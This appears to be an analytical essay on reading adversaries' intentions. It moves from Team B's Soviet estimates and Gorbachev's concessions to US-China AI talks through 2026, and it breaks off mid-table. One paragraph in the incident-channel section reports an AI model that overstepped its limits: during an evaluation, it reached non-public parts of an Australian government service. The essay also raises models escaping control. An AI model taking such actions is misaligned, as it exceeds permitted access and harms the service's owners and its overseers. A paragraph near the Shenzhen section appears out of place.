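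Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first nuclear arms agreements with Moscow, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In its report, since released by the CIA as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take a darker view of Soviet strategy than the agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated. Nobody set up another team to look for a good case that they were less ambitious.

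Team B complained mainly that analysts relied too heavily on satellites and other technical systems, and too little on what Soviet leaders said and wrote. To explain why Moscow was building so many weapons, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders thought much as Americans did, an error called mirror-imaging. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts supposed that Moscow wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack.

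Team B looked at Soviet military doctrine instead and concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It saw the same purpose in the scale of Soviet missile building, civil defence and protected command posts. It also concluded that Soviet leaders were committed to dominating the world and treated détente, the easing of tension with the West in the 1970s, as a way to weaken their opponents while the Soviet Union armed. Team B thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

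The suspicion about détente had some basis, since in 1976 the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme while belonging to a treaty that banned it. But military doctrine is weak evidence of intentions, because armies make plans to win even the wars they hope to avoid. If a general staff would write such plans with probability 0.95 under an aggressive government and 0.8 under a frightened one, the plans are only about 1.2 times as likely under the aggressive government.

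### Reading caution and absence as concealment

Team B's explanation of Soviet behaviour made it very hard for Moscow to look peaceful. Team B argued that, under Soviet doctrine, the Communist Party was to act cautiously and confuse the enemy when the balance of power was unfavourable, and to press its advantage when the balance improved. On this reading, Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war was a sign of growing confidence, and Soviet caution elsewhere meant only that Moscow was waiting for a better balance of power.

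This reasoning resembles the power-shift problem in signalling theory, in which a hostile state behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Team B was right that caution in such a case is poor evidence of peaceful aims, but it is equally poor evidence of hostile ones. Team B also did not say what Soviet actions would have changed its mind.

Soviet efforts to find American submarines show the problem more clearly. Moscow had spent heavily on detection methods that did not depend on sound, but American analysts had found no such system in service. Team B found this hard to understand after so much research, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It treated the lack of evidence as a reason to worry more, when it should have made a deployed system seem less likely. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a system exists, and a 50% chance that the United States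 would miss it if it did, finding nothing should lower the first estimate to about 18%.

Team B kept its suspicion about submarines even though a search had found nothing. In the same decade, American intelligence made the opposite mistake about biological weapons, dropping a correct suspicion without having searched.

### How the estimates held up

After 1976 the agencies moved towards Team B's view. They reported that the Soviet Union did not accept mutual vulnerability as a lasting basis for relations and aimed to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Moscow's denials had almost no effect on the American debate.

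Many Americans feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) checks this fear against the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who had privately admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. The papers include Soviet test results. Each distance in the table is the radius around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller distance means a more accurate missile.

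| Soviet multiple-warhead missiles | American estimate | Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|
| First versions, in service from 1974 | 470 m, revised to about 400 m after 1976 | 650 to 700 m |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220 to 280 m | 350 to 430 m |

Errors of this size matter a great deal against a silo, which can survive all but a very close explosion. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within $R$ metres, and half of all warheads land within $C$ metres, the probability that one warhead succeeds is

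$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/C)^2}$$

Suppose $R$ is 300 metres and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. The attack destroys 86% of the silos if the warheads are accurate to 250 metres, in the middle of the American estimate for the improved missiles, but 56% if they are accurate to 390 metres, in the middle of the Soviet figures. A planner who hoped to escape retaliation would find the lower figure much less attractive.

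In 1981 the agencies estimated that a strike of this kind could already destroy 75 to 80% of the silos for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. It did not decide to develop missiles accurate to about 220 metres until 1983, and began deploying them only in 1988. Some projections of Soviet warheads on land-based missiles were also as high as 14,000 for the mid-1980s, but the deployment figures in Katayev's papers imply between 6,000 and 6,500 in 1985.

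Team B was only partly to blame for this. The revision from 470 to 400 metres was small, and the agencies made a larger error when they mistook modest upgrades for a new generation of missiles they had been expecting.

Podvig concludes that Moscow probably never sought the ability to win by striking first. The best evidence is the late decision to build more accurate missiles, because a government planning to win a war in the early 1980s would hardly have waited until 1983. Poor accuracy alone is weaker evidence, since Soviet engineers might have tried to improve it and failed.

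Former Soviet officials told interviewers after the Cold War that the high command had understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. They had an obvious reason to describe themselves as defensive, so their claims need support from documents like Katayev's. But some of their testimony was less flattering, since it showed how badly they had misread the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet commanders noticed that American silos were poorly protected and close together. Because the missiles seemed unlikely to survive a first strike, the commanders inferred that they were meant for launching one. The Americans were also treating Soviet engineering choices as evidence of a plan to attack.

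In 1983 the CIA lowered its estimate of annual growth in Soviet military spending since 1976 from 3 or 4% to about 2%, and it found almost no growth in weapons purchases. The slowdown had begun in 1976, the same year Team B described an intense Soviet build-up that Western restraint had done nothing to moderate. Soviet spending was still enormous, and a struggling economy could explain the slowdown as well as peaceful aims could. Even so, a government racing for superiority by the early 1980s would probably not have held its weapons purchases nearly flat.

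A CIA draft memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to revere the report, discard it or treat it as a useful but unsteady step. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found outside review legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, but thought Team B represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. Pipes defended the team in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the team identified still harm American assessments. The warning about mirror-imaging seems worth keeping, because it was a good reason to consider other explanations of Soviet behaviour. But Team B adopted one of those explanations with little more evidence than the agencies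 had for theirs.

Soviet intelligence went further still in the early 1980s, when the KGB ran a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for nuclear missile attack. It made detecting Western plans for a first strike its agents' "main objective", according to the National Security Archive (2018). Business Insider reported that the programme's computer model assumed the United States would exploit Soviet weakness by attacking, and estimated only when it would do so. Agents were therefore gathering signs of an attack without weighing other explanations for them. Lights on late in a Western defence ministry, for example, would fit a budget deadline as well as preparations for war. It is uncertain how much the programme frightened Soviet leaders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) suggest that some of them did not expect a surprise attack, and several historians cited in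 *Able Archer 83 and the Myths of the Second Cold War* doubt that a NATO exercise in November 1983 nearly caused a nuclear war.

### What Gorbachev gave up

American officials who distrusted Moscow could easily dismiss Gorbachev's early offers, including the pause in nuclear testing, because he gave up fairly little by making them. His concessions were larger from 1987. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how American officials interpreted them, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from this and two other cases.

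In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's declared sites at short notice, watch the missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent post outside one missile factory.

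Moscow thus gave up a thousand more missiles than Washington and accepted inspections that its leaders had resisted for decades. But it also got rid of American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, in exchange for missiles of its own that could not reach the United States. A government that still meant to compete might have considered this a fair trade.

In November 1987, shortly before the treaty was signed, the American agencies judged that Gorbachev still had traditional objectives, including advancing communism at capitalism's expense. According to the CIA's text of that estimate, they thought he had adopted more flexible diplomacy because he believed it would serve those objectives better. The agencies later concluded that the treaty had not reduced Moscow's ability to wage nuclear war, and the Pentagon agreed. They were probably right, since Moscow kept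 thousands of long-range warheads. But their assessment of Soviet strength after the treaty did not explain why Moscow had agreed to such unequal cuts.

Caspar Weinberger, who had just left office as Reagan's defence secretary, was not reassured either. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he had wanted for seven years, but that this did not mean Moscow had abandoned its aggressive designs. By contrast, Yarhi-Milo finds that Gorbachev's acceptance of the American terms was a major reason Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider Soviet intentions in 1987, though neither was fully persuaded yet.

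The Soviet Union had roughly 100,000 troops in Afghanistan when Gorbachev announced in February 1988 that they would leave. The CIA had not foreseen the decision, but by March the American intelligence agencies believed it was firm. *USSR: Withdrawal From Afghanistan* (1988) put the chance that Moscow would delay or reverse it at perhaps less than one in five. The agencies thought Gorbachev wanted to end a war that he had little hope of winning and that was obstructing his plans at home and abroad. They also expected the withdrawal to earn him considerable goodwill, especially in Western Europe.

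Reagan and Shultz read more into the withdrawal, which they saw as the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to use force to keep its allies communist. Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had privately told Shultz in September 1987 that the withdrawal was coming. Shevardnadze risked little by making such a promise, but it became useful evidence once Moscow kept it.

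Shultz and the agencies both expected Moscow to withdraw from Afghanistan, but they disagreed about what the withdrawal would reveal about Soviet intentions. Weinberger thought it would reveal little. His view had some logic, because even an expansionist state may leave a war it is losing.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. Six divisions would leave Eastern Europe, along with units trained to land troops and cross rivers under fire. Withdrawing the river-crossing units may have been better evidence of Soviet intentions than the size of the cut, because an army needs them mainly to advance.

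In a special estimate completed less than three weeks earlier, the agencies had thought Moscow might withdraw some forces from Eastern Europe on its own, but they could not say when or whether it would. They expected any withdrawal to be aimed at political gain in Western Europe. They also predicted that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would refuse a NATO proposal that would require the Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO about 900. In 1990 the Pact's members signed a treaty that gave both alliances the same limit on tanks.

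The announcement alone did not change American estimates of Soviet strength, which shifted only in late 1989, after the withdrawals had begun. In October of that year the National Intelligence Council's memorandum *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, reproduced by Making the History of 1989, reported that Moscow was generally moving towards Gorbachev's original commitments, though not in the way some Soviet spokesmen had later described. It judged that Moscow would not cheat for a short-term advantage, because the West would almost certainly notice quickly and Gorbachev would lose the larger arms treaty he wanted. By April 1990 the council had concluded in *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* that the cuts had fundamentally weakened Soviet forces.

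Bush became president in January 1989. He had met Gorbachev on the day of the United Nations speech but did not take the speech as proof of anything. Some of his advisers wanted to support Gorbachev's reforms, while others suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies. In February he ordered a review of foreign policy. The CIA (1999) described the new administration as sceptical at first despite the concessions.

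Bush also had reason to be cautious even if Gorbachev was sincere. In *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989), the CIA warned that the Soviet Union was becoming unstable whatever its leader intended. A sincere leader who loses power cannot keep his promises, so even if Bush trusted Gorbachev, he had grounds for only limited confidence in the Soviet Union.

### Was it only a breathing space?

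In April 1989 the agencies set out their disagreements in the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West: The Gorbachev Challenge*. They broadly agreed that Soviet military spending would fall and Moscow would make further concessions over the next five to seven years, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

Some analysts thought Gorbachev needed a pause in the competition to let the Soviet economy recover. They pointed out that earlier Soviet reforms had failed and that earlier periods of détente had not lasted. They thought Moscow might well become aggressive again once it had gained what it needed, even if that took until the next century. Others believed that Gorbachev was also rethinking Soviet interests and ideology. They considered the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Moscow's growing tolerance of power sharing in Eastern Europe to be historic changes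 with enough momentum to last.

Some of the strongest evidence that the Soviet Union was seeking a breathing space was financial. The agencies calculated that leaving Afghanistan, destroying the INF missiles and carrying out the troop cuts could together save about 7.5 billion roubles a year, or 6% of Soviet military spending. A government in economic trouble gives up less by cutting its army than a prosperous one does, because it needs the money elsewhere.

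Other evidence suggested that the concessions did lose Gorbachev political support at home, which he might need to stay in power. The CIA's text of the estimate records that party conservatives and members of the military and security elites had criticised the test moratorium, the unequal INF cuts and the reduction in troops. Lost support is harder for an outsider to measure than a missile count, and a government could stage some of the criticism, but the removal of opponents from senior posts suggests that the quarrel was real.

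In 1988 Soviet factories produced more tanks than in any other year since the Second World War, and weapons purchases had grown by 3 to 4% a year under Gorbachev. Weapons production follows plans and contracts made years earlier, so it would probably have stayed high for a while even under a sincere leader, though a suspicious reader could easily have taken it as proof that the promises were false. The agencies expected tank production to fall.

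An example with illustrative numbers shows why the concessions did not settle the dispute. Suppose an analyst is 40% confident that Soviet aims have changed for good and 60% confident that Moscow wants a breathing space.

| What Moscow does | Probability if the change is lasting | Probability if it wants a breathing space | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts unequal INF cuts and inspections | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
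| Leaves Afghanistan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Cuts 500,000 troops without a treaty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Lets communist governments in Eastern Europe fall | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |

If the first three acts were independent, they would raise the analyst's confidence in lasting change from 40% to 73%. But a shortage of money could have produced all three. If it did, they may be little stronger as evidence than the troop cut alone, which would raise confidence only to 57%. A government that planned to resume the contest would want to keep its Eastern European allies and the territory between itself and NATO, so seeing Moscow let them go would raise confidence from 57% to 93%.

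The agencies recognised much of this in advance. They said they would watch over the next two or three years for whether Moscow accepted real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, carried out its announced cuts in full and converted a substantial part of its arms industry to civilian production. Over a longer period they would look for the rule of law, freer travel, published military budgets and a legislature that could oversee defence. According to Making the History of 1989, a history website that reproduces the estimate, it may have influenced the Bush administration's decision to test Gorbachev's talk of reform.

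The first test came within months. By the end of 1989, communist governments had lost power across much of Eastern Europe, and Soviet troops had not intervened to save them. Unlike Team B, the agencies had said in advance what sign to look for, so a sceptic could not easily decide afterwards that it had never mattered.

This sign was excellent evidence about Soviet policy in Europe but almost useless as evidence about biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was still developing in secret. Nor could anyone test the breathing-space theory's prediction of aggression after an economic recovery, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without recovering.

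### What leaders and agencies paid attention to

Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds about Soviet intentions by mid-1988, about a year before the intelligence agencies did, although the agencies had more information. Yarhi-Milo tried to explain such differences by comparing three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, the Reagan administration's from 1985 to 1988, and the British view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939.

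Yarhi-Milo compared two established theories with a new one. The behaviour thesis, based on the idea of costly signals, predicts that observers will respond to acts such as leaving a foreign war or signing a binding treaty. The capabilities thesis predicts that they will judge a rival mainly by whether its military power grows or shrinks. Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis is that people notice different evidence depending on their beliefs and jobs. On this view, leaders prefer vivid information, especially from meeting their counterparts, while intelligence agencies rely on the weapons data they are best at collecting. The 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* also covers a fourth theory, that observers look to military doctrine, as Team B did. Its chapter *US Decision Makers' Perceptions of Soviet Intentions* applies all four theories to the Carter administration.

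Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet acts differently. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the intervention was part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. Carter sided with neither until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, when he decided that Moscow was expansionist. At a summit six months earlier, he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Yarhi-Milo argues that Carter reacted so strongly to the invasion partly because he felt personally betrayed. Vance still thought the invasion was mainly defensive.

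None of the three cited the Soviet arms build-up to justify his view of Soviet intentions, although it would have helped Brzezinski's case. The intelligence agencies cited it constantly, and those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also tended to think Soviet aims were more aggressive. Analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then treating those estimates as evidence of intentions. If they began by assuming that Moscow wanted superiority, they would tend to find evidence that it did.

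Reagan and Gorbachev held four summits between 1985 and 1988. Reagan repeatedly cited his impressions from these meetings as a reason to trust Gorbachev, and eventually called him a friend. He was also impressed when Soviet citizens whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to get permission to emigrate. Moscow gave up far less by letting them leave than by destroying missiles, but Reagan had asked for this himself. Meanwhile, the agencies explained Gorbachev's diplomacy as a way to ease economic pressure and weaken NATO's support for new weapons.

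Personal impressions had worked much less well for Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Some British ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain gave up his view only in March 1939, when Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia.

The study shows which evidence people used, but Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not judge whether their conclusions were right. Reagan's faith in his own impressions helped him notice a real change, while Chamberlain's helped Hitler deceive him. These cases suggest that an impression is weak evidence by itself, since a skilled deceiver would try hard to make a good one. Even so, leaders often ignore their own experts in favour of impressions from face-to-face meetings, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's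 *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo.

The finding about intelligence agencies needs some qualification. Yarhi-Milo looked at the passages on intentions in formal joint estimates, many of which were written to assess Soviet forces and so would naturally discuss weapons. In Britain, the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, which left the military chiefs to count German aircraft and divisions. Agencies can also look beyond weapons. In the American estimate of April 1989, analysts argued about ideology, Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, and put liberalisation at the top of their list.

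### Did costly signals work?

Kydd, whose theory of reassurance depends on costly signals, thinks Gorbachev's larger concessions persuaded the West because a hostile Soviet Union would have been unlikely to make them. On this view, Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev at most helped.

The timing gives Kydd some support, because two summits without large concessions did not convince Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. He met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 and in Reykjavik in October 1986, but continued to regard Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. He and Shultz became convinced only in the spring of 1988, after the treaty, once Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections and independent courts. Meeting Gorbachev had not satisfied Bush either, and he was still cautious in early 1989.

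Weinberger and the agencies are harder for Kydd to explain, since they saw the same concessions and remained suspicious. But they might have started out much less confident that Soviet aims had changed. Suppose the three concessions before 1989 were independent, so that their likelihood ratios in the table multiply to 4.1. Someone who began 30% confident would then be 64% confident, while someone who began at 2% would reach only 8% and would probably still describe Moscow as hostile in memoirs and interviews. Weinberger's public statements fit this explanation as well as they fit Yarhi-Milo's view that he found the concessions irrelevant.

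Private records could help decide between Kydd's and Yarhi-Milo's accounts. Kydd's would look stronger if Weinberger's papers showed that he became even slightly less suspicious after the INF Treaty, and Yarhi-Milo's would if they showed that he never thought the treaty bore on Soviet intentions. The papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so the study had to rely on his memoirs and interviews.

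A better comparison would be between officials who held similar views in 1985 but spent different amounts of time with Soviet leaders. If costly signals mattered more than vivid impressions, both groups should have changed their minds by similar amounts, soon after each concession. If vivid impressions mattered more, the officials who attended the summits should have changed their minds more, and sooner after meetings than after treaties. Comparing Shultz with Weinberger cannot settle the question, because Weinberger was more hawkish from the start and also met Gorbachev less often.

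If Kydd is right, a government that wants to reassure a rival should focus on a few large concessions that a deceiver would refuse. If Yarhi-Milo is right, the same concessions may fail unless the rival's leader has dealt with the people making them and the rival's intelligence agencies can see the change in what they already count.

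## Government talks on AI between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in 2024 and did not do so again until 2026. Neither government has made a concession on AI comparable to Gorbachev's troop cuts, so the talks offer little evidence about commitments that require sacrifice. They are a better test of whether cooperation continues through crises, because over the same period the two countries went through a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan, a trade war, a change of American president, a spying scandal and new controls on AI chips.

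### One meeting in Geneva

Fudan University traces the official talks to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides announced no date for another meeting.

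In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not formally cover AI, but the two governments did not hold a second meeting on AI afterward. Outsiders could not tell whether Taiwan was the reason or whether neither side much wanted to meet again.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. It probably accepted this statement because it had little to lose. Formal arms talks could have led to questions about China's growing arsenal, whereas the statement involved no inspections and ruled out something that neither leader was likely to want. The Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for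 itself the month before.

China broke off one set of talks because of Taiwan, then reached a related agreement in Lima four months later. An observer who knew of only one of these events would have misjudged China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks, underestimating it from the suspension or overestimating it from the agreement.

### How the talks lapsed

The AI dialogue ended with the change of American president in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that one person who briefed the incoming Trump team recalled urging it to continue the talks. The person found the team uninterested because it took a far more laissez-faire view of AI.

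The trade war that spring was probably not the main obstacle to official AI talks. By November 2025 Trump and Xi had made a trade deal that covered fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), but the AI talks did not restart for another ten months.

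The gap is therefore weak evidence that Washington acted in bad faith, since a government seeking cover would have had good reason to keep the talks going. But it suggests that American promises about AI may not outlast the administration that makes them, which would give Beijing reason to discount those promises even if it thought every American negotiator was sincere.

Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They discussed how to grade AI risks and what each side meant by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that took part in the meeting. The participants could not commit their governments to anything,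 so the meeting is weak evidence of official intentions. But risk grading was on China's list of topics a year later, so the meeting may have made the official talks easier to restart.

### The restart in Beijing

Washington became interested in talks again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that alarmed both governments. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) noted that Mythos and its competitors had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and predicted that Chinese models would soon catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks on a large scale. Both governments now had a practical reason to talk, whatever they thought of each other's long-term aims.

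When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, Bessent said on the sidelines that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead", as CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the protocol would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

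On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the benefit of the international community. This project was much broader than the specific security problem Bessent had described, and Guo did not mention a protocol or nonstate actors.

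It took four more months to arrange a meeting. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side in September.

### The September agreement

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to affect national security. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty.

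Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the alert proposal, but it agreed to a channel within a week. A government that wanted AI talks mainly to loosen chip controls would have been less likely to accept talks on these terms. This is only mild evidence that China had a different main aim, because it may have expected to bring up the controls again later.

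The AI talks took place within trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This makes it harder to tell what it means when the talks continue or stop. Both governments wanted tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce, so they had reasons to keep meeting even if they cared little about AI safety. A quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could also end the AI talks even if neither side had any complaint about AI.

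Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both accounts. The table shows them side by side, along with the accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| September: the dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
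| September: its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| September: the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" | Ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
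| November: status of that point | Bessent said the presidents "agreed" | Xi said the countries "should" do it |

The September versions agree on nearly everything, though the American claim that the dialogue already existed is slightly stronger than the Chinese one. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the difference shows that Washington may announce an agreement that Beijing doesn't follow in public.

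Both sides also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the agreement, Guo said China was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). These positions conflict on global governance, but not on whether the two governments should warn each other about accidents.

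### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

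Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The US delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to US technology restrictions. In Lima that November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The leaders met anyway, for about an hour. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent later said that the Nvidia allegations did not come up in the meeting.

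Bessent described the agreement on military AI in three different ways in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

The differences would matter in a war. Suppose a general sends a swarm of drones to attack, and the drones choose their own targets for six hours. This would break the first version, because no human takes part in choosing targets, but it would comply with the last, because a human launched the operation. Whether it complied with the second would depend on whether each strike counts as a major action.

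China's account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua did not connect AI with military decisions. It did report that the two sides had "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it was willing to report an agreement where China recognised one.

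China may have accepted the military point in private and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a general exchange as a firmer agreement than the Chinese thought they had made. The dispute over "super intelligence" makes the second explanation more plausible. The nuclear statement of 2024 is better supported because both governments published it. Until China publishes something similar about Shenzhen, a receiver should treat the military agreement as one official's account of a conversation.

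### The missing November round

There appears to be no public record that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. According to EconoTimes, neither government had announced a date by 17 November. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still said in a caption that the round was scheduled for that month.

The silence is evidence that the AI round did not happen on time, because the governments publicised similar meetings. China's commerce ministry announced the AI exchange of 20 September within four days. It also disclosed the 13 November video meeting of the new Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, six days after it took place. An observer who was 70% confident that the AI round would happen on time, and who gives a completed round a 20% chance of still being unreported in early December, should lower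 that confidence to about 32% after finding no report.

The two governments could also disagree about whether they kept to the schedule. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Washington could therefore count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But an hour that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan would have left little time to work on how to test a model or report an accident.

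The delay matters because officials had left most of the details for November. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the next round would take up specific problems, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It named three subjects:

- which risks count as major, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
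- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI governance and let more countries be heard.

Bessent also named the alert channel in his speech, along with exchanging good practices for testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The Chinese commentary went further on alerts than Bessent's public offer. If failing to report an incident had consequences, the promise to report would be a tied-hands signal, which the September agreement was not. But the commentary was not an official proposal, so China gave up nothing by letting it appear.

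### An incident channel without a public threshold

The incident channel has a similar but more practical problem. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or how the other side should respond to an alert. There is also no public report that either government has used the channel, but this is weaker evidence than the silence about the November round, because both might prefer to keep an alert secret.

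A June 2026 incident shows why the threshold needs to be clear. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The American proposal covered threats to national security, so Washington could reasonably decide that it did not need to tell Beijing. But the incident might well qualify for the alerts proposed in the Chinese commentary, which would cover any model that escapes or runs out of control.

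If Beijing learned of a similar case from the newspapers, it might accuse Washington of breaking its word when Washington thought it had complied. EconoTimes cited a more dangerous possibility, raised by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested starting by sharing limited technical information without revealing sensitive details. The two governments could agree to this more easily, though an insincere government could share such information almost as easily as a sincere one.

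### What the talks survived

Several shocks have occurred since 2023, but the AI talks were not always under way at the time. The table shows what happened to the official AI talks separately from what happened to the wider relationship.

| Shock | Official AI talks | Other contact |
|---|---|---|
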